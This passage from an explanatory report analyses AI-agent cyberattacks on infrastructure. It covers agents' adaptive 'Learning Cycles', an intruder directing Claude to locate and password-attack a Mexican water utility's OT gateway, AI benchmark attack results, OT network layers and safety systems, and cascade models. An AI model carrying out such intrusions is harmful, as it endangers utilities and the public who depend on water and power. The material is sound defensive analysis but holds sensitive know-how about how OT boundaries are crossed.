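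The agents contributed persistence and some judgement about where to apply it. When a method failed, they ran sessions, labelled "Learning Cycles" in their logs, to search vulnerability databases and published research for other methods suited to the same system. They then used the results in the next wave. Agents can adapt to failure very quickly. Tenable reports that in an attack by the extortion group JADEPUFFER, an agent worked out why its attempt to create a login had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds.

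The framework also scored routes to choose between them. According to SecureWorld, the score combined the share of steps already confirmed with the estimated chance of an obstacle that the agents could not get round. Presumably it multiplied that share by the chance of meeting no such obstacle. A four-step route with three steps confirmed and a 20% chance of such an obstacle would then score 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. If another route scored 0.8, the agents would switch to it.

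SecureWorld reports that the framework gave the shared-login route a 99% chance of success, and treats the fact that 98.8% of accounts worked as proof that the estimate was good. But the 99% was the chance that the route would work, not the share of accounts it would work for. Once the first few accounts had got through without a second check, nearly all the others were bound to follow, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 84.

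The agents' ability to connect findings probably mattered more than the scoring. An employee number looks harmless by itself, but it worked as a password on the staff portal. Logging in produced a token, and internal systems accepted that token as valid. At Northmere, the personnel office might issue the numbers, the IT staff might set the passwords and the councils might run the shared portal. Each could review its own part and find only a minor fault. An agent with the results from all three can see the whole route. A good human tester can too, but a human team would struggle to do this across 21 systems for four days.

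Attackers with the same tools don't always use agents to break in. A lone operator known as KnYuan, who Palo Alto Networks researchers believe works from the Chinese city of Zhuhai, used Hermes with a DeepSeek model to scan for vulnerable systems. But according to Tenable, KnYuan's confirmed thefts came from manual attacks.

The published accounts also differ on who decided to attack the energy companies. Tenable writes that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, but also quotes Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, as saying that people selected the targets. If a person picked the energy companies, someone was interested in Taiwan's power supply. If the agents did, an operator could be attacked simply because an agent had finished with a ministry and was looking for another target.

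## From office networks into physical control systems

If the agents in Taiwan had broken into one of the seven energy companies, they would probably have started on the office computers that handle email and invoices. The computers that open circuit breakers are deeper inside the company. An intruder has to find them, reach them and know what to change, all of which human attackers have done without AI.

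### The layers of an industrial network

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University in Indiana developed in the early 1990s. They wanted a tidy way to organise factory computing and weren't thinking much about intruders. Security staff adopted the model later because it shows where to put barriers. A common version, which appears in Industrial Cyber Brief's *Pro-Iran group moves from defacing displays to controlling water-sector controllers* (2026), has seven levels. At Northmere Water they would look roughly like this:

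| Level | Purpose | At Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | Office IT | Email, payroll, billing |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between office and plant | A server that passes flow figures up to managers |
| 3 | Running the whole site | The archive of readings, pump schedules |
| 2 | Supervising the process | Control-room screens, the engineers' programming laptops |
| 1 | Controllers | The small computers that run the dosing pumps |
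| 0 | Physical equipment | Pumps, valves, chlorine sensors |

In a well-kept network, each level exchanges data only with the levels directly above and below it, so an intruder on a payroll laptop must cross several boundaries before reaching a pump.

Most level 1 devices are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which each repeat a short program many times a second. Engineers write the program on a level 2 laptop and load it as part of a project file, which also holds the equipment's names and settings.

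### Ways across the boundaries

Remote access is the most obvious route into the control systems, whether it is set up for Northmere's on-call engineers or for the pump maker. An attacker who steals an engineer's password and gets past any second check can reach whatever the engineer can reach remotely. That may include level 2, without passing through the office network.

An intruder can also reach the control systems through shared accounts. If the office and the control room use the same directory of staff accounts, an intruder who gains administrator rights on the office network also gains them in the control room.

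The data server that passes flow figures to managers needs connections to both the office network and the control system. The archive of readings, which engineers call a data historian, is also worth stealing. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends protecting it because attackers could use its contents to train models that help them prepare an attack.

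An attacker can reach a controller connected directly to the internet without crossing any of these boundaries. Such connections aren't part of the network's intended design. For example, a contractor might fit a mobile-network modem at a remote pumping station to avoid a two-hour drive, and the modem might still be there five years later. In an alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that vendors, installers and operators had fitted modems that may not appear in any records and that routine scans may miss. It said that even water companies with mature security should check for them.

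These crossings are hard to close. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that operators can't isolate some old systems without causing serious operational problems, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

### Reaching a controller, changing the process, causing harm

Three separate things must happen before an intruder who can reach a controller can poison a town, and each has different requirements. News reports tend to treat reaching the controller as enough.

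To reach a controller, an intruder needs a route to it and a password, if the owner has set one. With that access, the intruder can do some crude damage without knowing anything about water systems, such as changing the password, or changing the controller's network address so that the control room loses contact with it. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic. Even a failed attack might therefore interrupt a service.

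The intruder has to understand the process to change it deliberately. A controller at Northmere holds hundreds of values, and the intruder has to know which one is the chlorine target, what units it uses and what other equipment will react when it changes. Some of that information is in the project file, some is in drawings, and some is known only to two engineers who have worked there since the 1990s.

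To cause physical harm, the change also has to get past everything that engineers built to contain it. Suppose an intruder sets the chlorine target at one of Northmere's works to ten times its normal value. The works treats 60 million litres a day and normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 60 kilograms a day. The dosing pump can deliver at most 150 kilograms a day, so the dose can't rise above 2.5 milligrams per litre, which is half the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5. The intruder therefore can't poison anyone with chlorine, even with full control of the controller.

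The small pump does not help if the intruder stops the dosing instead. To guard against that, Northmere would need a safety system with its own sensor and controller that closes the outlet when the chlorine is too low. The separate controller matters because if the alarm and shutdown rules were in the pump's controller, an intruder could disable them and change the dose by altering one program.

The FBI, CISA and five other agencies report in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that an Iranian-affiliated group disabled shutdown and alarm logic in American controllers, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators. Separate safety systems can also be breached. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. When they tampered with the controllers, the safety system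 shut the plant down, as it was designed to. The owner lost production, but the shutdown led investigators to the intruders.

The last obstacle is a person who can drive to the site and work the valves by hand, which is a good defence for a day or two. The IT Nerd cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Northmere has sixty pumping stations, so its staff would be exhausted well before its water ran out.

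### Power grids, 2015 to 2025

Russian military hackers caused the first blackout known to come from a cyberattack, in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, they had used infected email attachments to enter the office networks of three regional electricity companies. There they collected staff logins and used the companies' remote access to get into the control networks. On the day of the blackout, they opened circuit breakers with the same software that the operators used, while some operators watched the cursor move. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The attackers had also sabotaged the devices that carry commands to the substations, so crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand.

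A year later the group attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's supply for roughly an hour. This time malware sent the commands automatically, using the protocols that grid equipment uses. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers also meant to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that restoring the power might damage the equipment. That part of the attack failed because a programming error reversed the relays' network addresses.

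Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has been far more patient. American agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept access to some operators' networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a future crisis. Most of the access they described was to office IT. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the group stayed for more than 300 days and took data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid, according to Dragos. An attacker would want that data to learn how a particular site works. Nobody has reported an interruption to service.

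On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Investigators blame Russian state hackers but disagree about which group. At the farms, the attackers came in through internet-facing security devices, found controllers that still had factory passwords, and damaged some of them so badly that they stopped working. The grid operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, yet the turbines kept turning and the electricity kept flowing. At the heating plant, security software blocked the program that was meant to wipe the computers. (Poland's national response team suspected that a language model had helped to write a wiping program used against a manufacturer the same day, which is the only hint of AI in any of these cases.)

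The attackers in the Polish case controlled equipment at dozens of sites but caused no loss of supply. Destroying a wind farm's controller prevents anyone from sending it commands, but turbines that are already generating don't need commands to keep running.

### American water systems in 2026

Attacks on American water systems have needed far less effort because so many controllers were connected directly to the internet. In a campaign that began in November 2023, an Iranian group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices. Some of its early attacks only displayed slogans on operators' screens.

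The group has since become more capable. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes findings by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The group spent 18 months assembling rented servers loaded with engineering software from several manufacturers. Every month from March to June 2026, it added tools for another family of equipment to one server. The group copied project files from exposed controllers, rewrote the logic and faked the readings that operators saw, all without needing a previously unknown flaw.

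The FBI, CISA and their partners describe in detail one case in which attackers loaded an altered project file that left the ordinary functions alone but overrode the instructions that kept the plant within safe limits. Such a change takes skill to make, and control room staff might not notice it for some time. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases" but do not say how severe they were.

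A cruder wave of attacks started on 27 July 2026. The attackers took over old controllers made by Rockwell Automation and changed their passwords and network addresses, which locked the water utilities out. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that by 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

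The published totals count different things:

- More than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to state officials whom McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, cites.
- More than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted during July, in at least 12 states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that most were controllers wired to a mobile modem.
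- "Dozens" of utilities in at least 12 states that reported intrusions, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

SecureWorld also reports CISA's view that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, but CISA's alert mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Both are defensible if "significant" means significant nationally. The attacks still caused a temporary, local loss of service, because households had to boil their tap water to make it safe to drink. The FBI and EPA add that the effect at each utility depended on what the controller did, which model it was and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

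As of 17 August, there was no evidence that AI played any part in the July wave, according to *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. It adds that most of the victims were small community systems with default or weak passwords. The FBI and EPA do not say who was responsible, and Greig writes that the attacks "allegedly" involved Iranians.

| Case | Route | Outcome |
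|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Office network, then the companies' own remote access | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware inside the control network | About an hour's power cut; the attempt to disable protection failed |
| Volt Typhoon, at least five years to 2024 | Mostly office IT | Data access and a long-term foothold |
| Poland, December 2025 | Internet-facing security devices and factory passwords | Damaged controllers; no loss of power or heat |
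| US water, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Lockouts, altered programs, some flooding and boil-water notices |

### What AI has done near control systems

The best-documented attempt involving AI took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. An unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to compromise 11 government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The security firm Gambit found the intruder's files and asked Dragos to study those about the utility. This may be the same campaign that Trend Micro traced through leaked conversations.

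Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what more than 350 of those files showed. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to look around. There is no sign that the intruder knew anything about industrial systems or was looking for them. Claude found a server that links the office to the control systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and ran an automated attack on the login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got any further.

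The attempt started at level 4 of the Purdue model and stopped at the entry point to the buffer zone. Claude found that entry point within hours of the first break-in, and Dragos says a person would normally take considerably longer. The intruder's tools also improved unusually fast. The software for controlling hacked machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

In August 2026, attackers were using AI to write programs that read and change the contents of Siemens controllers in the United States, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and three other agencies. The programs imitate ordinary monitoring tools. Some of the targeted controllers are safety controllers, and the main target sectors include water and energy. The agencies believe the attackers are mapping sites and practising for later disruption.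 The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI notes that the activity has mostly been reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack. The agencies don't link the activity to the July lockouts, which affected another manufacturer's equipment.

Tests give some idea of what AI could do with more freedom. Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, gave ten models information about a target and asked them to plan an attack. According to Sabin, the tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan:

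| Models | Share of attempts that produced a working plan |
|---|---|
| The best three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open model | 5.2% |

Oddly, some frontier models did worse than an open one. Safeguards may explain this, since a model that refused to plan an attack would presumably count as a failure, but Frenos did not name the models. For the next year or so, the 36.2% may matter more than the 90%, because the attackers the FBI has watched mostly use cheap Chinese models. The test also left out the hardest parts of an attack. The models were given the target information, and nobody carried out their plans. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes another test, which found that Claude could help develop strategies for attacking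 controllers that water utilities use.

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, goes further because the agent has to carry out the attack. It has seven steps, far fewer than the corporate range The Last Ones, but for a while it was the harder of the two. In results AISI published in March 2026, no model got past the third step. Claude Mythos Preview also failed at first, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 didn't finish when AISI tested it either, and dig.watch reported that no model had.

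That changed within weeks, when AISI reported on 13 May that Claude Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2026). With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, a model had completed a simulated industrial attack by itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved a much harder corporate range, so if the IT part of Cooling Tower held earlier models back, newer ones should find it easier.

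### Does AI replace the specialist?

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks AI is removing a protection that industrial systems have relied on for decades, which is that hardly anyone outside a handful of top state teams understood them. CBINEWS reports his argument that an attacker can now have an agent learn the systems and do the work, which would give second-tier groups an ability that only the best states used to have. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, several experts similarly told Alspach (2026) that the expertise and effort required used to deter hackers.

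Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the August reconnaissance was half of an attack, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done".

The opposing view comes mainly from Dragos, which found that the models in Mexico used well-known techniques and brought no new industrial capability. The broader argument is that a model can learn from manuals how a Siemens controller works, but no manual covers the valve that Northmere's engineers rewired in 2009. Safety systems also limit what a wrong setting can do. And an agent learns by trial and error, which is much harder when chlorine levels take hours to change and a mistake may alert an engineer.

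Because Frenos sells attack testing and Dragos sells monitoring, it is useful that readers can check the evidence one stage at a time.

Hultquist is right about AI's ability to find control systems. Claude found them in Mexico without being asked to look. Even Dragos, the company most sceptical about AI's industrial skills, accepts this point. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment".

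AI's effect on gaining access is more mixed. Attackers already needed little specialist knowledge to get into a controller that was on the internet with a factory password, as the July attackers showed, and AI-written programs reduce that need a little further. Where a controller sits behind a proper boundary, the only public attempt by an AI failed, and the only success came in a simulation. But Claude failed in Monterrey because a single password happened not to be on its list, which gives a utility little reason to feel safe. Dragos was also judging models from last winter, and newer ones may be more capable.

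Evidence is starting to undermine the idea that a site's own engineering will protect it from deliberate changes to a process. CyberAv3ngers obtained details of that engineering by copying the project file from the controller. A project file is largely code, and reading unfamiliar code is one of the things language models do best. The file won't record everything, such as the rewired valve, but it may well identify the chlorine target. However, no public case shows an agent rewriting a controller's program and producing the intended physical effect, so for such changes Hultquist's argument is still a forecast, though a reasonable one.

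Dragos's side has its strongest case on physical harm. Well-funded state teams have failed at the second half, which Proctor calls "cheap". They reversed the relay addresses near Kyiv, tripped the Saudi plant into a safe shutdown and left the Polish turbines running. AI might have helped with some of this. A model checking the code could easily have spotted the reversed addresses. It would have had more trouble predicting how a particular plant's safety controllers would respond to tampering, because the attackers could only find that out by building a copy or testing on the plant itself.

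The protection is weakest at small utilities, which often have simple processes and few separate safety systems. Their sites may also be similar to one another. The FBI and EPA noticed that contractors had set up similar networks at several of the July victims, so an attacker who understood one could repeat the attack at the others. If one contractor installed the controllers at all sixty of Northmere's pumping stations, an agent would need to learn the design only once.

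## How the loss of one company can disrupt national services

A country can lose fuel, prescriptions or flights when a company that many others depend on is disrupted, even if every pump, valve and circuit breaker still works. Five large cases between 2017 and 2025 show how this happens. One was an accident, and none is known to have involved AI agents. But an AI agent that broke into such a company could start the same chain of events without learning anything about industrial equipment.

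### Colonial Pipeline: shutting down to be safe

Colonial Pipeline employed about 950 people in 2021, according to its chief executive's statement to the US Senate (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Its pipeline supplies about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, according to The Hill (*Colonial CEO apologizes for pipeline attack’s impact*, 2021).

On 7 May 2021, a criminal gang called DarkSide hit Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. According to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021), the company halted shipments roughly an hour after discovering the attack. The gang had used a single stolen password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Investigators later found no evidence that the gang had reached the systems that run the pipeline.

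When Colonial had to decide whether to shut down the pipeline, it didn't know whether the gang had reached the control systems. Blount told senators that he feared far worse consequences given the uncertainty, according to Fortune (2021). With access to those systems, the gang might have been able to damage a line that carries petrol past people's homes. Colonial could have kept pumping only if it had been able to show, within an hour or so, that its office and pipeline systems were properly separate.

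The shutdown lasted five days and held up as much as 12.5 million barrels, at 2.5 million barrels a day. Worried drivers filled up early, and Hulsey (2021) reports that the buying frenzy drained 16,000 petrol stations. Fear was therefore partly responsible for the empty stations, and better information might have kept some of them open. Colonial also paid the gang $4.4 million for a decryption key.

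### Change Healthcare: a processor with few substitutes

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims, payments and prescription checks between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association. On 21 February 2024, a ransomware group called ALPHV BlackCat disabled much of it. As in the Colonial attack, the intruders had used a stolen password to sign in to a remote-access system that required only a password.

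Many hospitals couldn't confirm that an insurer would pay for a treatment, or collect the money afterwards, even though they still had their doctors, beds and drugs. The American Hospital Association surveyed about 1,000 hospitals from 9 to 12 March 2024. In the survey, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% reported an impact on direct patient care, such as delays in approving treatment (AHA, 2024).

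More than 80% of the hospitals surveyed said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Together, that group made up close to half of the sample and reported an effect of roughly $480 million a day. Much of this money was delayed rather than lost, but a small hospital can run out of cash while it waits. These figures may be too high, because the association lobbies for hospitals and badly affected ones may have been keener to answer. Even so, the 1,000 hospitals in the sample are a sixth of the country's total, so the disruption was clearly national.

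AHA found that the harm to a hospital depended on its cash reserves, its reliance on Change Healthcare and whether it had another vendor. Switching vendors during the crisis was slow because a new processor has to connect to each hospital's billing system and each insurer's.

### NotPetya: malware that spread past its target

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that permanently scrambled computers' data while displaying a fake ransom demand. It arrived in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software used across Ukraine, and then copied itself from machine to machine.

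Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had the same software, and the malware spread through their internal networks to their home countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and lorries queued outside its port terminals because staff couldn't identify the containers. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* gives the usual estimate of $10 billion for the total damage. The economists' post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent.

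Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that disruption at the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. They also found that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more, while those with spare cash or a bank credit line coped better. This is some of the best evidence on knock-on losses, because it comes from companies' accounts rather than a model. However, it covers a single attack, and profits are a poor measure of a public service, since a water company could post a normal profit in a week when a town had no drinking water.

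### CrowdStrike: one faulty part in millions of machines

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows, so if the program crashes, the whole computer crashes. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file that made the program check a 21st piece of data when only 20 existed, and computers crashed, restarted and crashed again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. The outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations, such as airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

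Repairing the computers took much longer than breaking them, because on many machines someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, fixing 8.5 million machines this way would take about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for more than a thousand people. Some companies found quicker methods, but someone still had to go in person to machines such as laptops in locked airport cupboards.

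Attackers who took over such a supplier's release process could do something similar on purpose, and they wouldn't withdraw the file.

### Jaguar Land Rover: a cost visible in GDP

At the end of August 2025, intruders got into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest carmakers. JLR shut down its IT to contain them, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks. There was little point in running the production line without the systems that order parts and register finished cars.

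The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies British cyber events for the insurance industry, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the country £1.9 billion (range £1.6 to £2.1 billion). JLR bore more than half of the loss. The Centre counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them small parts makers with no other customer of that size. It assumed that production would return to normal by January 2026.

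National statistics support the general size of the £1.9 billion loss. British motor vehicle output fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. The economy shrank by 0.1%, so without that fall it would probably have grown slightly. Over a full year, £1.9 billion is only about 0.06% of British GDP, so the national effect was small. But a parts maker in Solihull with only a month's cash might have failed, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR partly to protect such firms.

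The most expensive cyber event that the centre had recorded happened at a carmaker, and car-making is not on the British list of critical infrastructure sectors.

### A simple model of knock-on losses

Economists and engineers have tried to calculate these effects in advance. The inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang proposed in 2001, adapts a method for tracing how industries buy from one another. It has one equation:

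q = Aq + c

- **q** is a list with one number for each sector, its inoperability. Zero means the sector works normally, and 1 means it doesn't work at all.
- **c** is a list of the losses that the attack causes directly, before any knock-on effects.
- **A** is a table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the share of sector j's inoperability that passes to sector i.

Suppose an attack directly removes 20% of telecoms capacity. Telecoms depends on power with a weight of 0.5, and power depends on telecoms with a weight of 0.3. Nothing hits power directly, so:

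- telecoms = 0.5 × power + 0.20
- power = 0.3 × telecoms

Putting the second equation into the first gives telecoms = 0.15 × telecoms + 0.20. So telecoms loses 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.235, and power loses 0.3 times that, about 0.071. The same answer emerges if we follow the damage back and forth:

| Round | Telecoms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.2345 | 0.0704 |
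| Limit | 0.2353 | 0.0706 |

The knock-on effects here are small and die out quickly because only 15% of each telecoms loss comes back to telecoms. With stronger links, they can be very large. If both weights were 0.9, the equation would give telecoms an inoperability of 1.05, which is impossible because the maximum is 1, so an analyst would have to cap the results or stop relying on them.

The model also leaves out much of what decided the real cases.

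- **Stocks.** Mobile masts have batteries, and Northmere Water keeps ten days of treatment chemicals. In the model, a supplier's failure hurts its customers at once.
- **Substitutes.** The weights are fixed, so a hospital that has a second claims processor ready suffers as much as one that doesn't.
- **Repair time.** The equation has no clock in it. An outage of an hour and one of a month look the same. (Later versions add a recovery rate for each sector.)
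- **Thresholds.** Losses grow in proportion, so a direct loss twice as large does exactly twice the damage. Real services often cope well up to a point and then stop.

The weights can also understate how much one industry depends on another, because analysts usually derive them from national accounts, which record how much each industry spends on the others. A water company, for example, spends very little on chlorine but can't safely supply water for long without it.

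The model is still useful for ranking sectors by how far their failures would spread if nobody adapted, but it is much less useful for forecasting what an attack would cost.

### Sudden collapse, in theory and on real grids

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the servers that control them. Each power station is paired with one server, and each needs the other to work. A station or server also has to stay connected to the main body of its own network.

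Failures then spread back and forth between the two networks. When a power station fails, the server that depends on it fails too. Losing that server disconnects other servers, and the stations that depend on them also fail. A follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half the system.

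In mathematical models, a large network wired at random, with an average of four links per point, shrinks gradually as points fail and keeps a connected core until three-quarters of them have gone. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse completely when about 39% of the points in one of them fail at random. Just before that threshold, about 31% of each network is still working, and a slightly larger failure reduces this to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in coupled ones.

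Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, can make two networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. Random failures rarely hit a hub directly, but a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected point in the other and fail when that point does.

Power engineers object that when a line fails, its current shifts at once to every other path, according to the physics of the whole grid, and may overload a line hundreds of kilometres away while a neighbouring one is fine. In 2010, Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack compared measures based only on connections with a power-flow model, using 40 areas of the eastern American grid. In individual simulations, the measures were only mildly correlated with the size of the blackout in the model, and the researchers concluded that relying on such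 measures could be misleading.

In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues, including Hines, coupled a more realistic grid model to a communications network that helped operators respond during a failure. Stronger coupling made the system safer in all but the most extreme case, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. Later network models are also less crude. For example, *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) lets a point have several suppliers and fail only when it has lost too many of them.

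The engineers' argument is more convincing for power grids. The physicists cited the Italian blackout of 2003, but the official investigation traced it to a Swiss power line that flashed over to a tree and the overloads that followed. Grids can still collapse suddenly. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds on 28 April 2025, after voltages rose too high and generators disconnected to prevent damage. Many mobile masts kept working until their batteries ran down a few hours later. To predict both the blackout and the delay at the masts, a planner would have needed a model that included a threshold for grid collapse and stored supplies such as battery power. The input-output model includes neither, while the simple network model includes only a threshold and attributes it to the wrong cause.

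### What agents change

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Several signatories sell security products, but the autumn's rise in attacks suggests that their timeline was about right.

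#### Many small operators at once

Losing thirty small water companies on the same day might be a national concern, even though losing one is not. The ConnectWise case suggests that such clusters are more likely when companies share a supplier. Most of the extra damage comes from companies having to wait their turn for help.

Suppose thirty small utilities each need a specialist crew for five days, and the region has three crews. If the attacks are spread over a year, each utility gets a crew immediately and is restored after five days, for a total of 150 days of outage. If all thirty fail together, the crews can restore only three every five days. The last utilities are restored after fifty days, and the average outage is 27.5 days. The total is then 825 days, five and a half times as much outage from the same number of break-ins.

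If these were chemical suppliers whose customers each held ten days of stock, like Northmere, no customer would run short in the first case. In the second, 24 of the 30 suppliers would be down for more than ten days. The wait would be shorter if crews came from other regions or if utilities could do their own repairs. But an attack on many countries in the same week would keep the outside crews busy too.

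Agents may also cause more shutdowns like Colonial's. If an intruder crosses a network in a few hours, the operator who finds it has very little time to learn where it went, so the cautious choice is to turn everything off. If agents trigger ten such alarms a year instead of one, a company's precautionary shutdowns could disrupt service more than the attackers do, or the company could start to ignore the alarms.

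#### Flaws in components that everyone uses

A flaw in a component that thousands of organisations share can expose all of them on the same day. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free logging software built into a vast number of products. Many companies didn't know they had it. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain for a decade or longer, but in July 2022 it was not aware of any significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. Attackers still had to find each copy and work out what it was connected to. AI agents are good at this, so the next flaw of this kind may lead to significant attacks on critical infrastructure.

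Cryptography is the most widely shared component. RSA, one of the main methods, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. It can encrypt data and produce digital signatures, which computers check to confirm that a software update came from its maker. Someone who could forge a maker's signature could pass off malicious code as an official update without access to the maker's release process.

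On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind published two findings about RSA with 1024-bit keys, a size that most modern systems no longer use. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that AI agents made the findings under human guidance.

One finding concerns forged signatures. Many standards fill up a message with fixed data, called padding, before signing it. Experts knew that padding made forgery harder but not by how much. The agents found that it stops helping once the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. They then reproduced an earlier forgery experiment with far less computing. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the computation took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, down from 1,380. It ran for 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the earlier team. Most of the gain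 came from better code and organisation, not new mathematics.

The other is a way to break many keys with less computation, by doing much of the calculation once and sharing it among them. On Antipov's account, this preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key takes about a thirtieth of that. Breaking a hundred keys would then take about 4.3 times as much computation as breaking one. (WATTBA compares the saving with earlier bulk methods, which would make it larger still.) The saving is theoretical because nobody has built the program yet. Breaking a single key takes at least 500,000 core-years, so breaking a hundred this way would occupy DeepMind's 300,000 cores for about seven years.

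Neither finding threatens an operator today. Kovacs (2026) confirms in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. The forgery test used a simulated signing device and a problem chosen in advance. A real attacker would also have to get the device to sign about 4 billion chosen messages. At a thousand a second, that would take 46 days, and the pump maker should notice in that time. If the device computes the message's digital fingerprint itself, as many do, this form of the attack doesn't work.

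Old equipment is the worry because industrial machines often stay in service for twenty years or more, and a controller that accepts updates only with a 1024-bit signature may have no way to accept a stronger one. If Northmere owned sixty such controllers, it would have to replace the hardware.

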